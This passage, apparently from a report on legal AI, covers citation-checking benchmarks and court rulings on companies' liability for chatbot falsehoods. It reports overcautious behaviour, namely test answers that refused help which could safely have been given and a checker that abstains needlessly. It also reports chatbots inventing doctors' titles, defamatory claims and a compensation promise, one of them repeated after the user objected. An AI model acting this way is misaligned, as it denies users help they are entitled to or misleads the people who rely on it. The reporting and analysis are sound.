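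Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to look for the quoted words and to check the cited page rather than the case in general. On court opinions, GPT-4.1's recall for wrong pages rose from 38 to 66 percent, but its false positive rate rose from 11 to 23 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 59 to 78 percent, and its false positive rate from 12 to 36 percent. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more likely to flag any citation, good or bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its recall rose from 37 to 52 percent while its false positive rate rose only from 4 to 5 percent.

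The true rates are probably a little better than these, because some of the altered pages may support the claim by chance, and a model would be right to accept those. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Newer models have since replaced all fourteen configurations tested.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, found a related weakness in an easier setting. They used a language model to help write 3,396 short descriptions of 85 decisions by New York's highest court. Some descriptions were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and others added something it never mentioned. Seven models received the full decision each time, so page numbers did not matter, and they classified between 81 and 97 percent of the descriptions correctly. But they accepted 15.4 percent of the descriptions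 that the decision did not address, against 4.3 percent of those it contradicted. Additions are harder to detect than contradictions, which are visible in the text, because a model has to check the whole decision and ignore information from its training.

One decision mentioned only a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", while the description referred to leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Many models marked this as supported, because that is what the section covers. Demir and Canbaz count it as an error because the decision does not contain those words, though a practising lawyer might well call the description fair. But filling gaps from memory in the same way would let through a false quotation or an invented procedural detail.

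### How many warnings would be real

How many of a checker's warnings are real also depends on how many citations are wrong to begin with. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and two of them give the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning flagged 59.8 percent of wrong pages in Verma's court opinions and 13.1 percent of correct citations. At those rates it would flag, on average,

2 × 0.598 ≈ 1.2 real errors, and 98 × 0.131 ≈ 12.8 correct citations.

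The lawyer would get about 14 warnings, of which roughly one in twelve is real. If the model's chances of catching the two errors are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.598², or 64 percent. In general, if a share b of citations is wrong, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, then the share of warnings that are real is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, f matters more than r because the checker has many more chances to misjudge a good citation than a bad one. The table applies the formula to other results from the same experiment.

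| Checker, on 100 citations with 2 wrong pages | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter instructions | 1.0 | 5.0 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 1.2 | 12.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter instructions | 1.5 | 19.1 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stricter instructions | 1.6 | 35.7 | 4% |

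More of the same checker's warnings would be correct on a brief with more errors. If 20 of the 100 pages were wrong, GPT-5.4 would flag about 12 of them and raise about 10 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be real. A quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain errors. A carefully prepared brief should have far fewer, so precision on it is likely to be lower than the LePhantomCite figures.

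Warnings can be useful even when only one in twelve is real. A lawyer who read 14 of the 100 citations at random would find 0.28 errors on average, while reading the 14 that GPT-5.4 flagged would turn up 1.2, about four times as many. But the other 86 still contain 0.8 errors on average, and Florida's rule, for example, makes the signer responsible for those too. A lawyer can therefore use the flags to decide what to read first, but not as evidence that the rest is safe to skip.

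### Probabilities and second opinions

A checker would be more useful if it could also indicate how likely its answer was to be right. The general-purpose models in Demir's experiment returned only their choice of description. When the list lacked the right description, they still picked one for 38 to 86 percent of the passages. For example, one passage cited a bankruptcy case, *In re Bernal*, on whether a court should create a remedy in hindsight. With the right description removed, all six general-purpose models chose a similar-sounding one about remedies that a party had not pursued in time.

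Demir compared them with four decision models, a type of product that appeared in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev. A decision model is built on a language model but writes no text. The user supplies a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe trains Jev so that these probabilities match outcomes, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers given a probability of 70 percent should be right. Three of the four decision models answered "none of these" for the *Bernal* passage.

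If a model assigns a probability to "none of these", a firm can choose the threshold at which that probability makes an answer unsafe. For example, if the model gives 50 percent to one description and 30 percent to "none", a cautious firm can treat the answer as unsafe, while another can accept it. A lower threshold catches more missing authorities but also rejects more good answers.

At its default setting, Jev picked a wrong description for 30.1 percent of the passages that had no right answer, the lowest rate in the experiment. It also abstained needlessly on 26.2 percent of the passages that did have one, while every general-purpose model did so on less than 8 percent. Other decision models were much less cautious. Perplexity's pplx-decider abstained needlessly on only 1.8 percent of the passages with a right answer but picked a wrong description for 56.5 percent of those without one.

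The adjustable threshold did not put decision models ahead of the best general-purpose model either. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained needlessly on 4.2 percent of passages and detected 62.2 percent of the missing answers. pplx-decider detected 57.7 percent when its threshold was set to give the same rate of needless abstention. But on the original version of the task, where the right answer was always on the list, pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy at about one fifty-fifth of the cost.

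At that price, a firm can afford to get a second model's answer for every passage. Demir tested a rule that accepts Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider independently gives the same one and sends everything else to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all passages, but needless reviews, in which a person had to look at a passage although the right description was on the list, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

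Whether the pair is better than Gemini alone depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. If a wrong citation is k times as bad, the weighted total of errors per hundred passages is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The two are equal when k is 9.7/9.0, or about 1.1. A review takes a few minutes and a false citation can lead to a sanction, so almost any lawyer would put k far higher and prefer the pair. With k at 10, the best rule for most of the pairs Demir tested cut wrong citations to about 2 percent or less, but sent more than half of all passages to a person to read.

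This rule relies on two models making different mistakes, unlike asking one model the same question repeatedly. Demir and Canbaz's results suggest that models often do, since all seven of theirs were wrong on only 8 of the 3,396 descriptions. But at least four were wrong on 158 descriptions, so a majority vote would have been right about 95 percent of the time, slightly less than the best single model's 97 percent. The benefit in their test came from sending disagreements to a person.

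Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service. Demir therefore trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training took about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The copy answered 63.8 percent of the passages correctly, compared with 63.9 percent for Jev. It could run on a firm's own computers, but it inherits Jev's mistakes and needless abstentions.

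### How gaps in the records look like inventions

A checker that looks up citations also depends on a collection of records, and gaps in that collection can look like errors by the drafter. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Ovcharov put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models and extracted the articles of legal codes and the constitution that they cited. A program then looked up each article in an index of provisions that Ukrainian courts had cited in their decisions, and counted any article missing from the index as apparently invented.

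Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against two versions of the index. The earlier one, from May 2026, drew on about 467,000 citations in court decisions, and by that measure 15 to 21 percent of the models' citations were invented. The later one, from ten weeks afterward, drew on 331 million citations, and the share fell to between 0.1 and 1.1 percent.

Ovcharov used a separate register of Ukrainian legislation to look up 54 articles that the sparse index had rejected in answers from another system, a legal chatbot with retrieval. All 54 were real, so the sparse index was the less accurate of the two. In one answer, the chatbot had cited the six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences, and the sparse index contained none of them.

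The dense index rejected only four different articles from the four commercial models. The models had invented two of them: Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193, and Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308. The third was real, but no court decision in the index had cited it. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code. Its number falls within the code's range but appears in no edition in the register, so the article may have been repealed or the register may be incomplete.

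The arithmetic explains why a sparse index goes wrong so badly. If an index contains a random share p of all citations in court decisions, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The sparse index held roughly one citation in 700. An article with 5,000 citations would almost certainly appear in an index that size, while one with 1,000 would have about a 75 percent chance of appearing and one with 100 only about a 13 percent chance. So the sparse index mostly measured how often courts cite an article, and a model that cited a rarely litigated provision appeared to have made it up. Using only the formula behind these probabilities and the number of records, Ovcharov reproduced the sparse index's scores to within about two percentage points.

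In an earlier version of the work, Ovcharov reported the higher figures as a hallucination rate. They seemed believable partly because they were close to the error rates that Magesh and colleagues had found in American research tools. Ovcharov now argues that the 54 false alarms show the warnings gave no information about whether a citation was invented. In the earlier version, he had treated those false alarms as a sign that the check was cautious.

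Free American databases have smaller gaps, but these matter for the same reason. When Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 different citations from briefs written before ChatGPT, 2,854 of them, about 10 percent, were missing from CourtListener. A tool that treated every missing citation as invented would therefore flag about one genuine citation in ten. Some models came close to doing this. The LePhantomCite test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener search did not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent, because it often searched elsewhere before giving an answer.

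A better model can make up for some missing records, but it cannot confirm a page number that no available source contains. Better records would help every checker. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII." Americans who represent themselves have no equivalent. Until they do, a checking tool should at least distinguish "not in this database" from "does not exist" and give the date and coverage of the records it searched.

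### Whether an authority licenses the claim

A brief can cite a real case and describe it accurately, but still be wrong to rely on it because a later court has overruled it or it comes from another state. The case may also have a different procedural posture, meaning that it was decided at a different stage of a lawsuit. For example, a ruling that a plaintiff alleged enough for the case to go ahead does not show that a plaintiff making the same allegations would win at trial.

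Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that tests of legal AI should cover all of this. They call the standard legal warrant, and define it as a relation between a claim, the authority offered for it, and a context that includes the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the procedural posture. The authority warrants the claim if it meets five conditions:

- it exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies in that context;
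- it is current on that date;
- it has the standing the writer gives it, so that a dissent, for instance, is not presented as the court's ruling.

Only claims that could change what someone does need this treatment. A deadline counts, and a general remark that deadlines vary does not.

They also grade separately how the system responds when support is missing or partial. It might narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false assumption or abstain. For example, if a tenant asks how long he has to file a claim over broken heating, the system should ask where he lives, because the deadline depends on the location.

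To see whether people could apply these labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six legal questions and three answers to each: one that gives the usual rule with a real source, one that refuses, and one that states only what the authority supports. All 18 answers passed a check that their sources existed and were on topic, but five of the six usual-rule answers failed the test of warrant. One described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in *Dobbs*. The only usual-rule answer that passed gave a 30-day deadline for an appeal against a private company, where the usual rule does apply. The six refusals contained no false law, but all failed as responses because they withheld help that the system could safely have given.

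This exercise shows that the labels can separate answers that simpler checks treat alike. The authors wrote the answers themselves and chose questions that would bring out these failures, so the results do not measure how often real systems fail.

The obvious objection is the expert time required, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a first set of 250 questions, and more if the questions are hard. A language model could draft the labels, but it might accept a source just for being on topic, as Verma's models did, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want a legally trained reviewer to confirm any label on a high-risk claim. A check for warrant also requires information on how later courts have treated each decision, and CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law.

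Another objection is that lawyers often disagree about what an authority supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz answer that the labels should record the disagreement, and that a system should earn credit for reporting a conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled. They suggest testing their proposal by putting 20 to 50 questions to several public systems and scoring the answers both by warrant and by existing measures of relevance and citation support. They say that if the two methods nearly always agreed, the extra expert hours would be hard to justify.

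## Companies held responsible for what their chatbots said

Courts in Canada, Germany, China and the United States have had to decide whether companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. Nobody signs a chatbot's replies and takes responsibility for them, as a lawyer does for the citations in a brief. The rulings have depended largely on whether the claimant had to prove that the company was careless.

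### Air Canada's refund policy

On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could claim after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction on November 17, but Air Canada refused.

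In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as a case of negligent misrepresentation. This type of claim compensates people who lose money by relying on a careless false statement. It has five elements, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved them all:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
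- The statement was inaccurate. An Air Canada representative had admitted by email that the chatbot's reply contained "misleading words."
- Air Canada was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.
- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

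Rivers needed little evidence to find Air Canada negligent. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. It also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so Rivers had little evidence besides the wrong answer.

Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on it. The defence would have been weak even if the chatbot had resembled an employee, since companies are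 normally liable for what employees tell customers in the course of their work. It would also have left Moffatt with nobody who could compensate him, because a chatbot has no money.

The airline also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them as evidence, so that defence failed. Another company might do better with the same defence if it submitted terms that covered the issue.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 errors. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the decision lists the total as $1,630.36. It also lists the reduced-rate cost of the first flight as $474.23, but the fare, charges and tax ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23.

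The case is better known than its legal weight justifies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law academics, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt consulted it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Rivers did not have to decide what reasonable care means for a system whose replies nobody can list in advance.

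### A clinic's invented specialists

A German court dealt with a case closer to that problem in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, is run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. Asked two more questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. All three replies ended with an offer to book an appointment.

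The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The association relied on Germany's law against unfair competition, which forbids misleading commercial conduct, including false statements about a business owner's qualifications, if it could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make. The association therefore didn't need to find a patient the chatbot had misled or prove that anyone had lost money.

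Aesthetify replied that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot generated them autonomously from statistical probabilities and no person had decided what it would output. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's web pages and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false statements about the directors' qualifications. If Aesthetify's account is right, the case is another example of a system producing false statements from accurate documents.

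The Hamm court compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a user's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2021 that producing such a contract was the conduct of the company behind the software, even though no person decided on the individual document. The Hamm judges accepted that the contract software used text that people had written beforehand, which might not be true of the chatbot. They considered the difference unimportant because Aesthetify chose to put the chatbot on its website and could control what it produced.

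They cited Aesthetify's repair of the chatbot as evidence that the company controlled it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to give neutral replies to any question containing *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to remove the word from its replies. The repair shows that the company could have prevented the error, but the filter would also suppress true answers about other doctors Aesthetify had advertised, who did hold specialist titles. It might also let through the same false claim in different words.

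The court treated the chatbot's replies as Aesthetify's own conduct, so it did not need to find that the company had been careless. It added that Aesthetify would have lost even if carelessness had been required, because people choosing a cosmetic doctor are obviously likely to ask about qualifications, and the company should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered such questions correctly. The judges left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

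The court prohibited the three descriptions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered Aesthetify to pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. Aesthetify had repaired the chatbot, but the court still issued the injunction because the company had refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the statements. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, listed the judgment as not final in June.

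DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other text on a company's website. In both cases, the chatbot had made false statements about its own company that the company could easily have checked.

### Google's summaries of other people's websites

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a different kind of case, involving false statements by Google's system about other businesses. A German publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and places above its search results. In January, someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices.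 It also accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing names, and linked them to unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publishers.

The court, LG München I (2026), applied provisions of the German Civil Code that let a company demand that others stop violating its rights, including the right to its business reputation. German law distinguishes those who violate such a right directly from those who contribute to someone else's violation. An ordinary search engine counts as a contributor and has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. A claimant seeking an injunction does not have to prove fault in either case.

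Google argued that the overviews only displayed other people's information, but the court held that they were Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's three reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, including a list of recommended steps. It contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. And if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publishers might have had nobody to sue over less obvious ones, because the owners of the linked websites had never made those claims.

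Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. A summary that accurately repeats a false web page would be a harder test of that theory. Some of the accusations may have come from customers' online reviews, but the court held Google responsible for those too because Google had reworded them. Because the accusations were damaging, Google also had to show that they were true, and it could not.

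A higher court could uphold the result on narrower grounds. The Munich judges considered whether Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, and when Google referred them to an online form, they submitted it. A search on February 10 still brought up a similar overview. Google asked for more information on February 24.

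The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, again with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It refused to prohibit one that did not appear in either overview and another that the publishers had not shown to be false. In June, Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal and had described the case as about "specific and narrow errors." Before this ruling, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a Hamburg court had held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding.

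### A university campus that did not exist

In China's first ruling on an AI hallucination, the court did not hold the company responsible. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university, and the reply described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the next reply repeated the claim and included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. After he supplied the university's own admissions information, the app produced a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

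*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, sets out the court's reasoning in China's first lawsuit over a generative AI hallucination. The court rejected the supposed promise of compensation because software is not a legal person, and so cannot make a legal commitment or act as a company's agent or messenger. It also found that the developer had not used the app to convey such an offer and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the app generated. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

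Liang also claimed compensation for the wrong information itself. The court classed the app as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It reasoned that the app had no single defined use to check its quality against, that its output was not usually highly dangerous, and that the developer had limited ability to foresee or control that output. The court also feared that liability without fault would hold back the industry.

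It then asked what care the developer owed, and divided the answer into three duties:

- prevent content that the law prohibits, which is the strictest duty;
- warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an additional warning at the time when important interests are at stake;
- use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, such as retrieval.

The court concluded that the developer had taken reasonable care, since it had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used retrieval. Liang would have lost even if the developer had not taken reasonable care, because he had no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his decision.

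The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. Its reasoning may not protect the developer of a medical chatbot. In CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons report that the court would expect stronger safeguards in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. They also note that Liang suffered no harm, which leaves open what developers owe people harmed by a false answer.

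Differences in the facts help reconcile the Hangzhou and Air Canada rulings. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, spent money relying on the reply and could prove the amount. Liang asked a general-purpose app about a university the company didn't run, and found the error himself. The app's promise of compensation is the closest parallel to Moffatt's case, because it concerned what the company itself would pay. But people use an airline's customer service page to find out what the airline will do, and they have less reason to treat a general chatbot's improvised offer as company policy.

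### Defamation claims in the United States

American claimants have mostly sued for defamation. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT's summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

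Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent grounds for the decision, one of which was that ChatGPT's answer did not defame Walters. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the claimant. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong, and he knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. The ABA Journal reported that ChatGPT had at first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

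The court also found no fault. An ordinary person suing for defamation has to prove negligence. The court held that Walters was a public figure, who has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. Finally, he could not recover damages, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

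Goldman argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a weak claim reveals little about when developers might be liable. A state trial court heard it, and that court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. A better test is *LTL LED v. Google*, a suit by a Minnesota solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the staff that, according to Google searches, the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. As in the Munich case, the complaint alleges that Google cited sources that did not contain the false statement.

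According to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, this case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of losses. In its complaint, Wolf River says a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had assured them that the claims were false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not rule on whether the overviews were defamatory.

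### Proving fault when nobody wrote the sentence

When a newspaper prints a false accusation, the claimant's lawyer can ask the reporter what she knew and whom she called. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before Riehl read it, so there was no author to question. A claimant has to show that the developer was careless in earlier decisions about training, testing and safeguards, and that a more careful developer would have prevented the error.

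Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would be strict liability, or liability without fault, because no amount of care could satisfy such a standard. If an app answers a million questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, its developer can predict about 1,000 wrong answers a day but not which ones. In the Georgia court's view, that general knowledge does not prove negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters produced no expert to dispute this. Goldman points out that industry practice is a difficult standard to apply to OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice itself.

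A claimant who can show that a safeguard was missing may still struggle to prove that this caused a particular answer. Aesthetify argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the false titles. Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou court, wrote in *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao* that no output can be fully reproduced. Repeating the question and getting a correct reply does not show what went wrong the first time. The company also usually holds the best evidence, such as test results and records of which documents the system retrieved. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, proposes presuming fault when a company handling personal information generates false statements about someone, so the company would have to prove it had been careful.

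Fault is easier to prove when a chatbot has a narrow purpose. A clinic can predict that patients will ask about its doctors' qualifications, and an airline can predict questions about refunds, so each could test its chatbot on those questions before launch. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot, however, cannot check every fact about every university. The table compares the cases on this point.

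| Case | Subject of the false statement | Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt (Canada) | The company's own refund policy | Yes, and did | C$812.02 |
| Hamm (Germany) | The company's own directors | No | Injunction, €260 in costs |
| Munich (Germany) | Two publishers | No | Interim injunction |
| Hangzhou (China) | A university | Yes, and failed | Claim dismissed |
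| Walters (Georgia) | A radio host | Yes, and failed | OpenAI won |
| LTL LED (Minnesota) | A solar company | Yes | Undecided in January 2026 |

The German courts did not need to find intent or negligence because the claimants wanted the statements stopped. The publishers would have had to prove one or the other if they had asked for damages under the same part of the Civil Code. The lack of a human author even helped the publishers. Google could invoke freedom of expression, but the court gave this less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction.

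### Whether a warning is a defence

Most chatbots carry a warning that AI can make mistakes. In the Georgia case, the warning helped show that a reader like Riehl would not take the answer as fact, and in the Hangzhou case it counted as evidence of reasonable care. Google and Aesthetify made the related argument that people already know AI is fallible, and both lost. The Hamm judges saw no evidence that consumers distrust chatbots. They thought that many people trust a computer more than a person, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to disbelieve.

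The Munich court accepted that users might know they should check the links, but held that a false statement does not become lawful just because readers could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which publishers must get right and which some readers never read past. The court also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so neither German ruling settles whether a company would be liable if it placed a prominent warning right beside the false statement.

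A good argument for the defence is that users learn from warnings when to check, and that companies should have a reason to provide them. An American Enterprise Institute essay praises the Georgia ruling for encouraging AI companies to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate output for accuracy and not to treat it as their only source. A user who has read this and can easily look up the answer bears some responsibility for relying on the output without checking. If courts gave warnings no weight, a developer that was honest about its error rate would be no better off than one that hid it.

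However, Goldman observes that if standard warnings defeat defamation claims, no such claim against an AI company can succeed. The same warning appears beside correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. It also doesn't help the subject of the false statement. Wolf River never agreed to Google's terms, and its customer reportedly left even after the chief executive had denied the claim. Checking an answer about a company's own policy means asking the same company again, and Rivers saw no reason why Air Canada's customers should have to do that.

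A warning should therefore count for more when the reader knows the system's limits and can check the answer elsewhere, as Riehl did, but for little when a company offers the chatbot as the place to get the answer or when the person harmed never used it.

### Who answers for a supplier's system

Air Canada and Aesthetify deployed the chatbots, and their customers did not need to work out who had built them. The Hamm court held that Aesthetify was responsible for its contractor's failures as well as its own. Whether Aesthetify could recover the money from the contractor would depend on their contract. A business that buys a chatbot should settle this before launch, because it may otherwise have to pay for an error it had no part in.

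Google, OpenAI and the Hangzhou developer all offered their own systems directly to the public, so they were both developers and deployers. None of these rulings decides whether Moffatt, for instance, could have sued the maker of Air Canada's chatbot. A customer usually has no contract with the maker and would have the same difficulty proving fault that Walters had. Strict liability for defective products would remove that difficulty. The Hangzhou court refused to apply strict liability because it did not consider the app a product, but new European Union rules expressly treat software as a product.

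## The European Union's product liability rules and wrong AI output

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective goods cause. In the European Union, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which Walters failed to prove in Georgia and Liang failed to prove in Hangzhou. The EU's first rules, from 1985, applied to "movables" and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted. Wagner (2024) recounts in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that for a long time commentators relied on the fact that software came on a disk, which was a movable. That argument no longer worked once people downloaded their software.

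The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 rules and lists software as a product. Recital 13, in the explanatory preamble, gives AI systems as an example and treats software the same whether people install it or use it over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that has a product made for it or puts its own name on one, which could include a business that offers a contractor's chatbot under its own brand. An injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the language model inside a chatbot, and the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

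The new rules cover products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text applied them to products marketed "after 9 December" and kept the old rules only for products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Where safety law sets no threshold, an update counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot might meet both conditions, though a developer that had planned for such replacements in its risk assessment could argue otherwise.

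### What a claimant must prove

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, given the product's foreseeable uses and intended users. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Aesthetify's argument that nobody had decided its chatbot's output would therefore carry little weight under these rules.

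The EU's product liability rules impose liability without fault, but not for every error. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that software errors are to a large extent unavoidable and that the public can't expect absolute safety. National courts will have to decide, for instance, whether people can expect an app that assesses skin lesions to be free from the risk of error.

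The directive has a single definition of a defect, which leaves open whether a court should judge each AI answer separately or the software as a whole. American law, by contrast, separates manufacturing defects from design defects. Suppose a health assistant states a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers. A court might treat each answer like a bottle from a factory, in which case the dangerous one is defective however rare it is. If the court instead judged the software as a whole, the developer could argue that software with this error rate is as safe as anyone can expect.

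Only some kinds of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Only people can claim, not companies.

### Disclosure and the presumptions in Article 10

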